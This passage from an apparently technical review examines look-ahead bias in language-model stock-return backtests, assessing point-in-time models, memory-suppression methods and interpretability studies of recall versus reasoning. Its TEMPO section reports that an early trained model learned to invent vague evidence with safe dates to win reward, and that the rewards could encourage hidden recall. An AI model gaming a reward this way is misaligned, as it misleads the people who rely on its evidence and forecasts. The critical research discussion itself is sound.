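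These tests would reveal a large leak but could easily miss a small one. The 2016 version of ChronoGPT failed to complete a sentence about the Brexit referendum, even though the vote took place six months before its cutoff. If a model can miss an event that its training data covered heavily, a few hundred misdated articles about share prices might not show up in such a test.

Yan and colleagues checked their 2020 model on ordinary company news by measuring the probability it assigned to headlines from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. The probability fell steadily after 2020, as expected if the model had learned nothing from later text.

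### "Modest" bias in headline embeddings

To measure the bias, He and colleagues used headlines from the Dow Jones Newswire. They turned each company's headlines for a day into an embedding, then predicted the next day's return with a ridge regression fitted only to earlier months. The simulated strategy bought the tenth of shares with the highest predictions and bet against the tenth with the lowest. For ChronoGPT and ChronoBERT, the embeddings came from the version with a cutoff at the end of the previous year. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios for January 2008 to July 2023.

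| Model | Training data end | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | The year before each headline | 4.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | The year before each headline | 4.80 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 4.18 |
| FinBERT | December 2019 | 3.86 |
| StoriesLM | December 1963 | 3.42 |

The strategy trades every day and gives small companies the same weight as large ones, so trading costs would absorb much of these returns. But the costs should be similar for all the models, so the comparison between them is still informative.

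Llama 3.1 has five times as many parameters as ChronoGPT, and its training data cover the whole test period, yet it had no significant advantage. He et al. therefore call the look-ahead bias "modest". StoriesLM, a small model trained only on news articles published up to 1963, supports this conclusion because it still achieved 70% of Llama's Sharpe ratio. Most of the apparent skill seems to require only a basic reading of the headline and a regression trained on past returns.

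However, a performance gap between ChronoGPT and Llama can reflect differences in reading ability as well as leakage. In a March 2025 draft, He and colleagues used a ChronoGPT with only 124 million parameters, and its Sharpe ratio of 4.48 was significantly below Llama's. The gap disappeared once the team trained a larger ChronoGPT, but someone reading only the draft could have attributed it to Llama's knowledge of the future.

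Comparisons within the series are better evidence. If memory helped much, the 2024 version should have done best in every year. Instead, the version from the end of the previous year beat most of the others, including later ones. He and colleagues suggest that a model interprets news best when it was trained on text from the same period, because phrases such as "supply-chain disruptions" change meaning over time. If they are right, a later version may gain from memory but lose from misreading, much as company names both helped and distracted the model in the masking experiments. The "modest" effect would then be a net effect, and memory's own contribution could be larger.

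### The estimate of 54% to 62%

He and colleagues also asked chat models directly, without a regression, whether each headline was favourable or unfavourable for the company's shares, and traded on the answers from January 2007 to July 2023. ChronoGPT's chat version achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95. Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could have memorised the outcomes, achieved 1.53 and 1.76 respectively.

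Dividing 0.95 by 1.76 gives 54%, and dividing it by 1.53 gives 62%. He and colleagues conclude that at least this share of the apparent predictability survives without leakage. They call the estimate conservative because ChronoGPT is smaller than both models and had much less training. Qwen processed about 31 times as many tokens. A clean model with Qwen's ability would presumably score above 0.95, which would raise the surviving share.

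That argument is reasonable, but the percentages depend heavily on which models are compared. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct could also have memorised the outcomes, yet it scored only 0.38 in the same test, which would put the surviving share at 250%. In a similar test by Yan and colleagues, with headlines from 2014 to 2024, ChronoGPT's chat version scored 0.59 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 3.75, which would put the share at 16%. The score of 0.95 is also imprecise, because with less than 17 years of data its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.4. The range of 54% to 62% is therefore much less certain than "at least" implies.

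### Full-sample models without an advantage

Kelly and colleagues compared versions of the same model on Dow Jones articles from January 2014 to May 2020. For each share, they averaged the embeddings of a month's articles and removed the part that known company characteristics could explain. They treated each of the 4,096 numbers in the remaining embedding as a trading signal, and combined the signals into the portfolio that would have had the best Sharpe ratio in the past. They did this once using, for each year, the version from the end of the previous year, and once using the final 2024 version throughout.

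The two kinds of portfolio performed similarly, and the PIT-4B models had Sharpe ratios of roughly 1.0 to 1.5. Kelly and colleagues then tested whether either portfolio earned returns that the other could not explain. For the fine-tuned models, the point-in-time portfolio had an unexplained return of 11.3% a year (standard error 3.7), and the full-sample portfolio had one of 4.5% (standard error 2.4). Without fine-tuning, each portfolio's unexplained return was about 3.5%, and neither figure was significant at the 5% level.

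The full-sample model also had a technical advantage, because a single fixed version produced all its embeddings. The point-in-time embeddings came from a new version each January, so the meaning of each number could shift from year to year. Even so, the full-sample portfolios did no better. Kelly and colleagues suggest that training on later text changes a model's embeddings without making them more useful for predicting returns.

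The design was not well suited to detecting recall of individual price reactions, though, because averaging a month's articles would blur any trace of what happened after one headline. The sample also covers less than six and a half years, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.4.

### The premium of 26.4 basis points

Yan and colleagues got a result that looks very different. They had models rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), then used the same kind of regression as Gao and colleagues to relate the ratings to the next day's returns.

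The clean answers for each year came from the version with a cutoff at the end of the previous year, while the biased answers all came from the 2024 version. Yan and colleagues tested their own models and the two older series in this way. The table shows the change in return, in basis points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each signal.

| Model | Clean signal | Biased signal | Clean Sharpe ratio | Biased Sharpe ratio | "Lookahead premium" |
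|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 | 26.4 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 7.7 |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 | 40.1 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 | 12.2 |

For ChronoGPT the premium was not significant, which Yan and colleagues attribute to its weak performance overall.

They emphasise the premium of 26.4 basis points for the instruction-tuned DatedGPT, which has a t-statistic of 10.65. The whole signal strengthened by only 17%, from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points, and the Sharpe ratio rose by 14%. A reader who saw only the premium could easily think that knowledge of the future had nearly doubled the signal's strength.

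The premium is so much larger because it measures something else. Yan and colleagues split the biased signal into the clean signal and a residual, which is the difference between the two versions' answers:

biased = clean + (biased − clean)

They then estimate a separate coefficient for each part:

return = β₁ × clean + β₂ × (biased − clean) + fixed effects + error

The residual is +1 if the clean version answers "neutral" and the 2024 version answers "good", and 0 if the two agree. A positive β₂ means that when the versions disagree, returns tend to move in the direction of the 2024 version's answer. The premium is β₂ multiplied by the standard deviation of the residual, so it describes the disagreements and cannot be added to the 28.3. This is clear for the base version of PIT-4B, whose premium of 40.1 is larger than the effect of its entire biased signal.

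### Disagreement without any memory

The residual can predict returns even if neither model knows the outcomes. Suppose two analysts read the same headlines on the day and each misreads some of them. If the first says "neutral" and the second says "good", the news is more likely to be good than if both had said "neutral". The second analyst's disagreement therefore helps to predict the return, even though it uses no information from the future.

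The published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the clean and biased answers of the instruction-tuned DatedGPT. By a rough calculation, if the 2024 version had predicted returns no better than the clean versions did, with the same correlation between their answers, the regression would still have produced a premium of about 19 basis points. Most of the reported 26.4 basis points could therefore arise without any look-ahead bias.

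Reversing the split gives the same conclusion. If the biased answers are the baseline and the clean versions' disagreement with them is the residual, the clean versions earn a "premium" of about 13 basis points. Their training data did not include the outcomes, so this premium can only reflect differences in how the versions interpret the headlines.

The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is a better measure of the bias, but it is less certain than a t-statistic of 10.65 suggests. The two estimates have standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.2. The t-statistic of the difference is about 1.4 if the errors are uncorrelated, and about 2 if they are as strongly correlated as the models' answers. All four models in the table improved, which makes chance less likely, but they were tested on the same headlines and returns, so their results are not independent.

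Some of the improvement may also come from better reading comprehension. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, the instruction-tuned DatedGPT scored 47.4% with a 2013 cutoff and 53.6% with a 2024 cutoff. Yan and colleagues doubt that better training data explain the stronger signals, because the clean versions of PIT-4B performed steadily after 2014. A placebo test could settle the question by comparing the 2014 and 2018 versions on headlines from 2019, which neither could have memorised. Any advantage of the 2018 version would show how much a more recent cutoff helps when neither model has seen the outcomes.

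### Why the three results differ

The three studies disagree less about the size of the bias than their summaries suggest. Neither Kelly and colleagues nor He and colleagues found a net gain from future knowledge within their own series. In the test by Yan and colleagues, the two strongest signals gained 10% and 17%. The weak signal from the fine-tuned PIT-4B gained 64%, but that was only 3.8 basis points.

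Part of the remaining difference probably comes from how each study used the models. ChronoGPT achieved a Sharpe ratio of 4.92 when a regression interpreted its embeddings, but 0.18 when Yan and colleagues asked its base version for a judgement directly. The headlines and dates also differed, but a regression fitted to past returns can clearly compensate for a model that answers questions badly. The regression may also give no weight to outcomes the model has memorised, since these help only if they change the embedding in a way that predicted returns in earlier months. He and colleagues therefore describe look-ahead bias as specific to the model and the application.

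Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect than knowledge of the future. In the test by Yan and colleagues, the signal from the base version of Llama-2-7B was worth 35.3 basis points and the signal from its chat version 13.4, although both had learned the same outcomes in their original training. The clean PIT-4B's signal was worth 29.6 basis points, more than the 26.9 for Google's Gemma-3-4B, which could have memorised the returns. Subtracting one model family's result from another's could therefore give an estimated bias that is large and positive, negative or zero.

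### Small models and large ones

None of these series contains a model large enough to show how much a frontier model gains from memory. In recall tests, small models were much less accurate on market returns than large ones. The training text may reduce recall further, since pages chosen for their educational value probably contain little about daily share prices. A commercial model could therefore have a large bias even if a model with 1.3 billion parameters has a modest one.

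Measuring a large model's bias in the same way would require retraining it without the later text. Even PIT-4B took about 28,000 GPU-hours to train. Kelly and colleagues write that avoiding look-ahead bias sacrifices "very little" performance, but their 2024 version averaged 58% on seven tests of reasoning and language, compared with 69% for Gemma-3-4B. On a set of easy school science questions, the scores were 54% and 82%.

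Point-in-time models are more useful for checking whether a result depends on knowledge of the future at all. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper in which Didisheim and others found that share prices respond inefficiently to news. The pattern remained when Didisheim's team repeated the analysis with the models from He and colleagues, so finding it does not require a model that has learned later outcomes.

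A result that disappears with a point-in-time model is harder to interpret, because the model may be too weak for the task. Running the latest version from the same series on the same data can help. If that version also fails, the series probably lacks the necessary ability. If it succeeds, the researcher still has to separate memory from better reading, and the natural next step is the placebo test with two older versions.

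## Suppressing the model's memory and measuring what is lost

The point-in-time models are all smaller than the commercial models people use for forecasting. Another design keeps a large model but weakens its memory of outcomes. If its forecasts then get worse for dates before the training cutoff but not for dates after it, the lost performance probably came from recall.

Researchers need to test both periods because suppression can also damage knowledge that a forecaster could properly have used:

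- loss before the cutoff = recall removed + other damage;
- loss after the cutoff = other damage.

The difference measures how much recall the suppression removed, provided it did the same amount of other damage in both periods. Some recall may remain, so the total could be higher.

Permanently deleting facts from a model doesn't suit most backtests, because a forecast dated 2010 should be able to use the 2008 crisis while one dated 2006 should not. Ding and colleagues therefore distinguish unlearning, which removes information permanently, from suppression that depends on the forecast date.

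### Two small models that correct a large one

In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) propose divergence decoding. They fine-tune one small model on material that the large model should forget, such as text from after 2010, and another on material it should keep, such as text from before 2010. They then use the difference between the small models' predictions to adjust the large model's predictions.

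The adjustment applies to logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token:

adjusted logit = L(large) + α × [L(keep) − L(forget)]

This is the same as multiplying the large model's probability for each token by (q/p)^α and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here q is the "keep" model's probability for the token, p is the "forget" model's, and α sets the strength of the adjustment.

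Suppose the large model gives "up" a probability of 90% and "down" 10%, the forget model gives 80% and 20%, and the keep model gives 50% each. With α = 1, the adjusted probability of "up" is 69%. It falls to 53% with α = 1.5 and to 36% with α = 2. A second version of the method bans the k tokens that the forget model favours most relative to the keep model.

If the small models were exact copies of the large model and its retrained counterpart, setting α to 1 would recover the retrained model's predictions. *UCD* (2025), which describes a closely related method, shows that smaller models can also work if the difference between them is roughly proportional to the difference between the large ones. This proportionality is hard to check in a backtest because nobody has the retrained large model.

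### Takeovers and airlines

Merchant and Levy tested divergence decoding on company takeovers, using a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 as the large model and 4-billion-parameter versions as the small ones. From 294 large American deals, they kept 41 that the large model could usually recall and the small model usually could not. They split these into two sets and suppressed one set at a time. They then told the large model that it was the end of the previous year and asked which companies each buyer might acquire.

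The model named the suppressed targets significantly less often. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 77.9% to 77.6% with the logit formula, and to 75.1% with the version that bans tokens.

Merchant and Levy excluded deals that the small model already knew, because fine-tuning on them would have changed it less. This made the test easier. Even small models know the most famous events, such as the 2008 crisis, so the method may work least well on the events that models remember best. It is also unclear how often the model should have named the targets. An analyst might reasonably have suggested Activision Blizzard as a target for Microsoft, so a rate of zero would be too low.

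The second test concerned airline shares. Gemma's choices seemed to reflect the old reputations of Southwest and United, whose fortunes had since reversed. The forget model learned from reports on 2014–2016 and the keep model from reports on 2022–2024, and the adjustment reduced the bias. This helps an investor today, but a backtest needs to suppress the newer information instead. Neither test compared trading results before and after the training cutoff.

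General benchmarks, where a retrained model is available for comparison, provide stronger evidence of forgetting. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, report that the method clearly beat earlier ones at removing facts about fictitious authors, but did less well at preventing word-for-word recall of news articles. They also trained a single model to imitate the adjusted one. Under repeated questioning, the imitating model revealed no more about the fictitious authors than the retrained model did.

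They warn that too much suppression would distort a backtest. If forecasters at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model whose memory of the recession had been suppressed too much would give a lower probability. The example with α = 2 has the same problem, because the adjusted model gives a rise a low probability although the keep model is neutral. Its forecasts would be worse than those of a model with no knowledge of the outcome, so the loss of accuracy would overstate recall's contribution.

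### FinCAD and the memory prompt

FinCAD, the method that Li and colleagues propose in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, needs no additional models. It runs the same model on two prompts. One contains the share, the date and a summary of past prices. The other contains the share and the date but no price data, and adds an instruction intended to activate the model's memory. FinCAD combines the two sets of logits:

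adjusted logits = (1 + α) × L(data prompt) − α × L(memory prompt)

An optimisation program searched for the memory instruction by proposing different wordings and scoring them by how often the model then recalled whether a share rose or fell. The researchers used up to 200 examples from 2005–2015, each covering about three months, and left out price changes under 5%. For three of the five models in the main test, the program kept the original instruction, which asked the model to recall what it knew from training. For Phi-4, it chose an instruction to analyse a corporation's "financial resilience" in a crisis. The final choice relied on at most 40 examples, so a wording could easily have been chosen by chance.

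The wording matters because of how the formula works. Suppose memory adds m to a logit and the price data add d, so that the data prompt gives m + d. If the memory prompt gives only m, the result is:

(1 + α)(m + d) − αm = m + (1 + α)d

The formula has left the memory intact and only increased the weight of the data. It reduces the memory only if the memory prompt activates it more strongly than the trading prompt does. If the memory prompt gives 2m and α is 1, the memory cancels out, but the weight of the data still doubles. A change in trading results may therefore come from the extra weight on past prices as well as from the loss of memory.

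### How the strength adapts

FinCAD sets α separately for each share and date. It has the model complete a sentence about which way the share went after the date, and measures the uncertainty between "up" and "down" on a scale from 0 to 1. It also does this for 12 dates between 2006 and 2015 to find the model's usual uncertainty about that share. Up to a maximum, the strength is:

α = α_max × min(1, σ/σ_ref) × max(0, (H̄ − H)/Δ)

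H is the uncertainty on the given date, and H̄ and σ are its average and standard deviation over the 12 dates. σ_ref and Δ are scaling constants for each model. The σ term reduces the strength if the model is about equally confident on every date, which suggests a general opinion of the company. The last term is zero unless the model is more confident than usual. The formula does not measure whether the model's confidence is justified, so a confident guess can also increase the strength.

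### The cut of 67.1%

The main test used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and five very large companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. Each model traded one company's shares at a time, starting with $100,000, from 2010 to 2020 and again in 2025. The table shows how FinCAD changed four of the models' final portfolio values in the 2010 to 2020 period, for these companies and for six smaller ones. Each figure is the average of the percentage changes for the individual companies.

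| Model | Five very large companies | Six smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | −67.1% | −50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −45.4% | +6.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | −19.1% | +21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +26.5% | −6.3% |

The fifth model, DeepSeek-7B, also earned less on the large companies, but its average change on the smaller ones was a gain of 33.5%.

Starling's cut was the largest, but it is not good evidence of recall, because Starling lost almost as much on smaller companies, which models usually remember less well. Qwen's results fit the expected pattern better, with a large loss on famous companies and none on average for the others. However, the researchers ran each test only once and sampled the models' answers randomly, so chance could have affected all these figures.

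The choice of shares also makes the losses hard to interpret. All five rose enormously between 2010 and 2020, so anything that made an agent hold fewer shares would have cut its profits. Qwen's ordinary agent earned less than buying and holding on each of the five. On Nvidia, it ended with $1.09 million, while buying and holding would have produced $1.38 million. With FinCAD, the agent ended with only $237,000. Memory may still have helped the agent keep shares it would otherwise have sold, but nothing in the returns suggests that it recalled when to buy and sell.

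### Why 2025 hardly changed

In 2025, after all the models' stated cutoffs, FinCAD had little effect on the three larger models, whose portfolios stayed within $8,000 of the originals. For Phi-4, the strength of the subtraction was zero on every trading day, so the two portfolios were identical. For Qwen, it was above zero for only two of the five shares. Because the method mostly switched itself off, the result does not show that the subtraction is harmless when it is active.

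Phi-4's suppression almost entirely switched off long before its stated cutoff of June 2024. Its average strength fell from 0.68 in 2010–2012 to 0.05 in 2013–2015 and stayed near zero. Qwen's average strength rose from 0.40 in 2010–2012 to 1.52 in 2019, then fell to 0.16 in 2025, which is much closer to the pattern we would expect if strength followed memory.

Li and colleagues also tested general ability, using a fixed suppression strength for each model. For four models, the average score over five benchmarks changed by between −1.7 and +2.2 points. DeepSeek's average fell by 4.3 points, and its score on mathematical word problems fell by 21.3. Qwen's fixed strength was 0.81, but in the trading test its strength averaged 1.06 and reached 2.16 for Microsoft stock. The benchmarks may therefore understate the damage in trading.

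### The eleven-model leaderboard

FinCAD might still help identify which models will do well after their cutoffs. Li and colleagues had eleven models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500, then compared their Sharpe ratio rankings in 2010–2020 with those in 2025. They calculated the rank correlation for every group of seven models and averaged the results. FinCAD raised the average from 0.779 to 0.846, while masking names lowered it to 0.547 and a stronger instruction to ignore the future lowered it to 0.482.

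The improvement depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked second in the earlier period but seventh in 2025. FinCAD moved it down to fifth in the earlier ranking. Without Qwen, the published Sharpe ratios give a correlation of about 0.93 before FinCAD and 0.89 after it. The 2025 ranking also covers only one year. Li and colleagues call the leaderboard result descriptive and don't treat the lost returns as an exact measure of contamination.

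### Training a model to choose evidence by date

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, argue that leakage is a problem of how models use knowledge, not of what they store. A fact can be valid evidence for one forecast date and a leak for an earlier one, so a model should keep the fact and learn when to use it. TEMPO teaches this with reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes 12 answers to a question about a past event. Each contains a list of dated evidence, an explanation and a prediction.
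2. Another language model checks whether the dates are plausible and corrects those that are not. A claim counts as leaked if its date is later than the forecast date.
3. If any of the 12 answers contains a leak, each answer earns a reward of e^(−0.5n), where n is its number of leaked claims. An answer with no leaks earns 1, and an answer with one leak earns 0.61.
4. If none contains a leak, the rewards depend on the accuracy of the prediction and the quality of the evidence and explanation.
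5. Training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

Zhang and Stadie trained two Qwen models on three tasks: ranking five shares by their six-month returns, predicting athletes' salaries and predicting court decisions. In the table, "before" means the original model, instructed to ignore later information, and "after" means the model trained with TEMPO. Performance scores range from 0 to 1, and random share rankings would average 0.5.

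| Task and model | Leaked claims, before → after | Performance, before → after | Original model on post-cutoff questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, Qwen3-30B | 5.4% → 2.5% | 0.584 → 0.625 | 0.476 |
| Shares, Qwen3.5-35B | 12.7% → 2.4% | 0.690 → 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Salaries, Qwen3-30B | 8.1% → 3.7% | 0.607 → 0.658 | 0.454 |
| Salaries, Qwen3.5-35B | 11.9% → 1.7% | 0.558 → 0.631 | 0.549 |
| Court cases, Qwen3-30B | 2.2% → 0.7% | 0.757 → 0.804 | 0.707 |
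| Court cases, Qwen3.5-35B | 2.1% → 0.6% | 0.675 → 0.741 | 0.647 |

Zhang and colleagues had earlier proposed using the drop in performance under TimeSPEC as a sign of how much contamination had contributed. This doesn't work for TEMPO, because performance fell in only one of the six cases. TEMPO also trains models to do the tasks better, which can hide a loss of recall.

### What TEMPO's leakage count misses

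The trained models did much better on pre-cutoff share rankings than the original models did on post-cutoff ones. Zhang and Stadie take this as confirmation of genuine prediction, but surviving memory could equally explain it, because the pre-cutoff test covered the start of the pandemic, which both models had learned about. The researchers tested only the original models on post-cutoff questions, so the results don't show how well the trained models predict outcomes after the cutoff.

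The rewards could even encourage hidden recall. Once all 12 answers cite only early evidence, a model gets a higher reward for predicting the known outcome correctly, whether it infers it or remembers it. The share-ranking training also used outcomes from July 2020 to June 2024, after the test period, so it could have taught the models which companies would do well.

Leaked claims are not always memories either. In one example, the original model listed closing prices for five energy companies on 29 May 2020, six months after the forecast date. Zhang and Stadie describe these as the actual prices, but the model evidently invented them. The listed prices imply that all five shares had risen, Chevron's the least, when in fact the pandemic had hit the whole sector and Chevron had done best.

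Removing invented claims lowers measured leakage without removing any recall. On the validation questions about shares, training cut Qwen3-30B's leakage rate from 37.2% to 1.7%, while its performance stayed at about 0.49, no better than chance. The proof that TEMPO reduces leakage applies to the measured count of dated claims, not to memory's influence on the prediction.

A claim can have a plausible date and still be false. An early version of TEMPO learned to invent vague evidence with safe dates, so Zhang and Stadie added the rewards for quality. In the energy example, Occidental's revenue fell by 14% in the original model's output but rose by 10% in the trained model's output for the same quarter. At least one of these figures is wrong, but neither counts as leaked.

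### What the controls can rule out

A post-cutoff test can rule out serious general damage to forecasting if the suppression is active and the sample is large enough. Running FinCAD on 2025 data at the strength it used for 2010–2020 would provide such a test. The models cannot recall outcomes from 2025, so any loss in performance would have to come from something other than suppressed recall of those outcomes.

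Suppression may still harm forecasts for one period more than the other. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that a model's legitimate knowledge also varies with distance from the cutoff. A model with a 2024 cutoff has learned much more about Nvidia's business in 2018 than in 2025. Removing everything the model had learned about Nvidia could therefore harm its forecasts for 2018 more than those for 2025, even if it had memorised no share prices.

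Tests of general ability can reveal broad damage, such as DeepSeek's loss in mathematics, but not the loss of knowledge about a particular company. Researchers could check for that loss by asking the model, while the suppression is active, what the company's products were at the forecast date and who its competitors were then.

Neither control shows that the memory is gone. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) used standard unlearning to make a model forget the names of fictitious authors. When prompted with the opening words of the usual answer, the model still gave the right name about 90% of the time. The unlearning had mainly suppressed the wording of the answer.

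If suppression leaves performance unchanged, researchers should repeat the recall questions in several forms while the suppression is active. Correct answers would show that the suppression had failed, while wrong answers would suggest that it had worked, though outputs alone cannot prove that a model has forgotten.

The takeover test suggests a better control, because Merchant and Levy suppressed one set of deals and left the other alone. A researcher could divide past share returns at random, suppress the outcomes in one half, and compare the forecasts for both halves. Market conditions and the age of the model's legitimate knowledge would be similar in the two halves, so a greater loss in the suppressed half would be much better evidence of recall. The estimate of recall could be too low if suppressing one company's outcome also weakened the memory of related companies, or too high if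 the suppression pushed forecasts away from the remembered outcome, as in the example with α = 2.

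## How recall and inference differ inside a language model

Every method so far relies on a model's answers or the probabilities it gives them. Interpretability research studies the computation that produces an answer. If recall and inference used different parts of the network, a tester could see which parts contributed to a forecast.

Examining a model's activations can show whether a remembered outcome influenced a particular forecast. It cannot show what a model trained only up to the forecast date would have predicted, because the two possible worlds in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' proof contain the same trained model and differ only in what that earlier model would have predicted. Outside researchers can examine activations only in open models.

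### Layers, probes and patches

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. The next layer adds two terms to that list:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is a token's activations after layer l. The term aₗ comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The term mₗ comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes one token at a time. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's activations to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

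A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a text concerns 2007 or 2019. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Even if a probe could predict a share's return from the activations, that would not show that the model's forecast depended on the return.

Activation patching can test whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. They can also switch components off, which is called ablation or knockout.

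### How a model retrieves a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, retrieves facts. One prompt stated that the Space Needle is in downtown, and the model continued with "Seattle". They ran each prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, they recorded all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely.
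3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one activation list from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that list is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At this token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

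Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, added detail by blocking attention between chosen tokens. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they described three steps:

1. Early MLPs add many associations to the last token of the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel" and "Stark".
2. The relation, here "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
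3. Attention heads use the relation to pick the matching association, "Apple".

The third step appeared in about 70% of predictions. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

Later work has complicated this account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several mechanisms contribute to recall and that their effects add together. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the older pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs. Restoring early attention outputs had a large effect in these Qwen-based models, but removing the same outputs from a restored run had little effect. A stronger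 knockout, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, again supported the role of attention.

Restoring a fact by patching one part of a network doesn't show that the model needs that part to recall it. Researchers have often checked such findings by editing that part and seeing whether the answer changes, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the part was necessary or the best one to edit.

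Unlike the facts in these experiments, a past return belongs to both a firm and a date. A model cannot retrieve Kodak's surge of 29 July 2020 from the company's name alone. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes how a model could handle such cases. In its example, an MLP first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for that particular person, then retrieves associations such as "plays basketball". A model might combine "Kodak" with a date in the same way, but none of these studies tested market outcomes.

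### Switching off recall or reasoning

The most direct evidence that recall and reasoning are separate processes would be that damaging one leaves the other intact. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by comparing activations on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, identifying the components that responded more to one type, and disabling them.

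| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Control set of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This is the expected pattern if the processes are partly separate, but the experiment is small. With 30 prompts of each type, a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five answers. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experimental section describes only the Qwen model, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work.

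The paper's claim that early layers handle recall and later layers handle reasoning is weaker still. In its cross-validation, only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning, while those that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25.

Recall and reasoning prompts are also easy to tell apart by their form. A recall prompt might ask for the capital of France, while a reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Some components may therefore respond to the form of the question rather than to whether the task requires recall or reasoning. This difference in form is absent in a backtest, where the model receives the same question whether it remembers the outcome or infers it.

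### One direction for reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed a simpler internal marker. They averaged a model's activations over questions that require reasoning and over questions that require memory, then subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(reasoning) − mean(memory)

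The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The position of a question's activations along r indicates whether the question resembles the reasoning group or the memory group. Steering changes the activations h to h + αr while the model runs. A positive α moves them towards the reasoning group and a negative α moves them towards the memory group.

The direction separated reasoning questions from memory questions in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question required. Steering also improved accuracy, raising Gemma 2 9B from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning questions of one broad benchmark, although gains on the school mathematics test GSM-8K were only 0.8 to 4.1 points across the four models. The researchers used a positive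 α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions, so they had to know each question's type in advance.

Hong and colleagues' most relevant result for backtests compares two sets of maths problems of the same type. GSM-8K is public, so models may have memorised its answers, while GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers in those problems. Pushing models towards memory lowered performance on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM-8K, and a very small push slightly improved GSM-8K scores. They suggest that the models had seen GSM-8K in training and partly relied on memory to answer it. This is plausible, but if the altered problems are harder, any disturbance to the models might also lower performance on them more.

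The main difficulty in applying the direction to return forecasts is that it comes from questions labelled as recall or reasoning, not from evidence of how the model answered them. A prompt that gives a headline and asks for the next day's price looks like a reasoning task, so its activations could lie on the reasoning side even if the model recalls the price.

Vocabulary may explain much of the separation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated the comparison in Qwen3-0.6B with 400 questions, half from mathematics tests and half from trivia collections. A single direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00, matching a probe that used all 1,024 activations. But a classifier given only the words in the questions reached 0.99, so the direction might largely distinguish mathematics from trivia.

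Nabi also tested whether the direction persists after further training, using a published version of the model that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Nabi calculated the direction separately in each version and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.453 across layers, with a minimum of 0.173. Each version's own direction still separated the groups perfectly.

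The direction had therefore moved a long way but was still related to the old one, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The study does not report how well the old direction classified questions in the new version, which someone reusing a detector would need to know. Until this is tested, recalculating the direction after every model update is safer.

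### Loss curvature and memorised text

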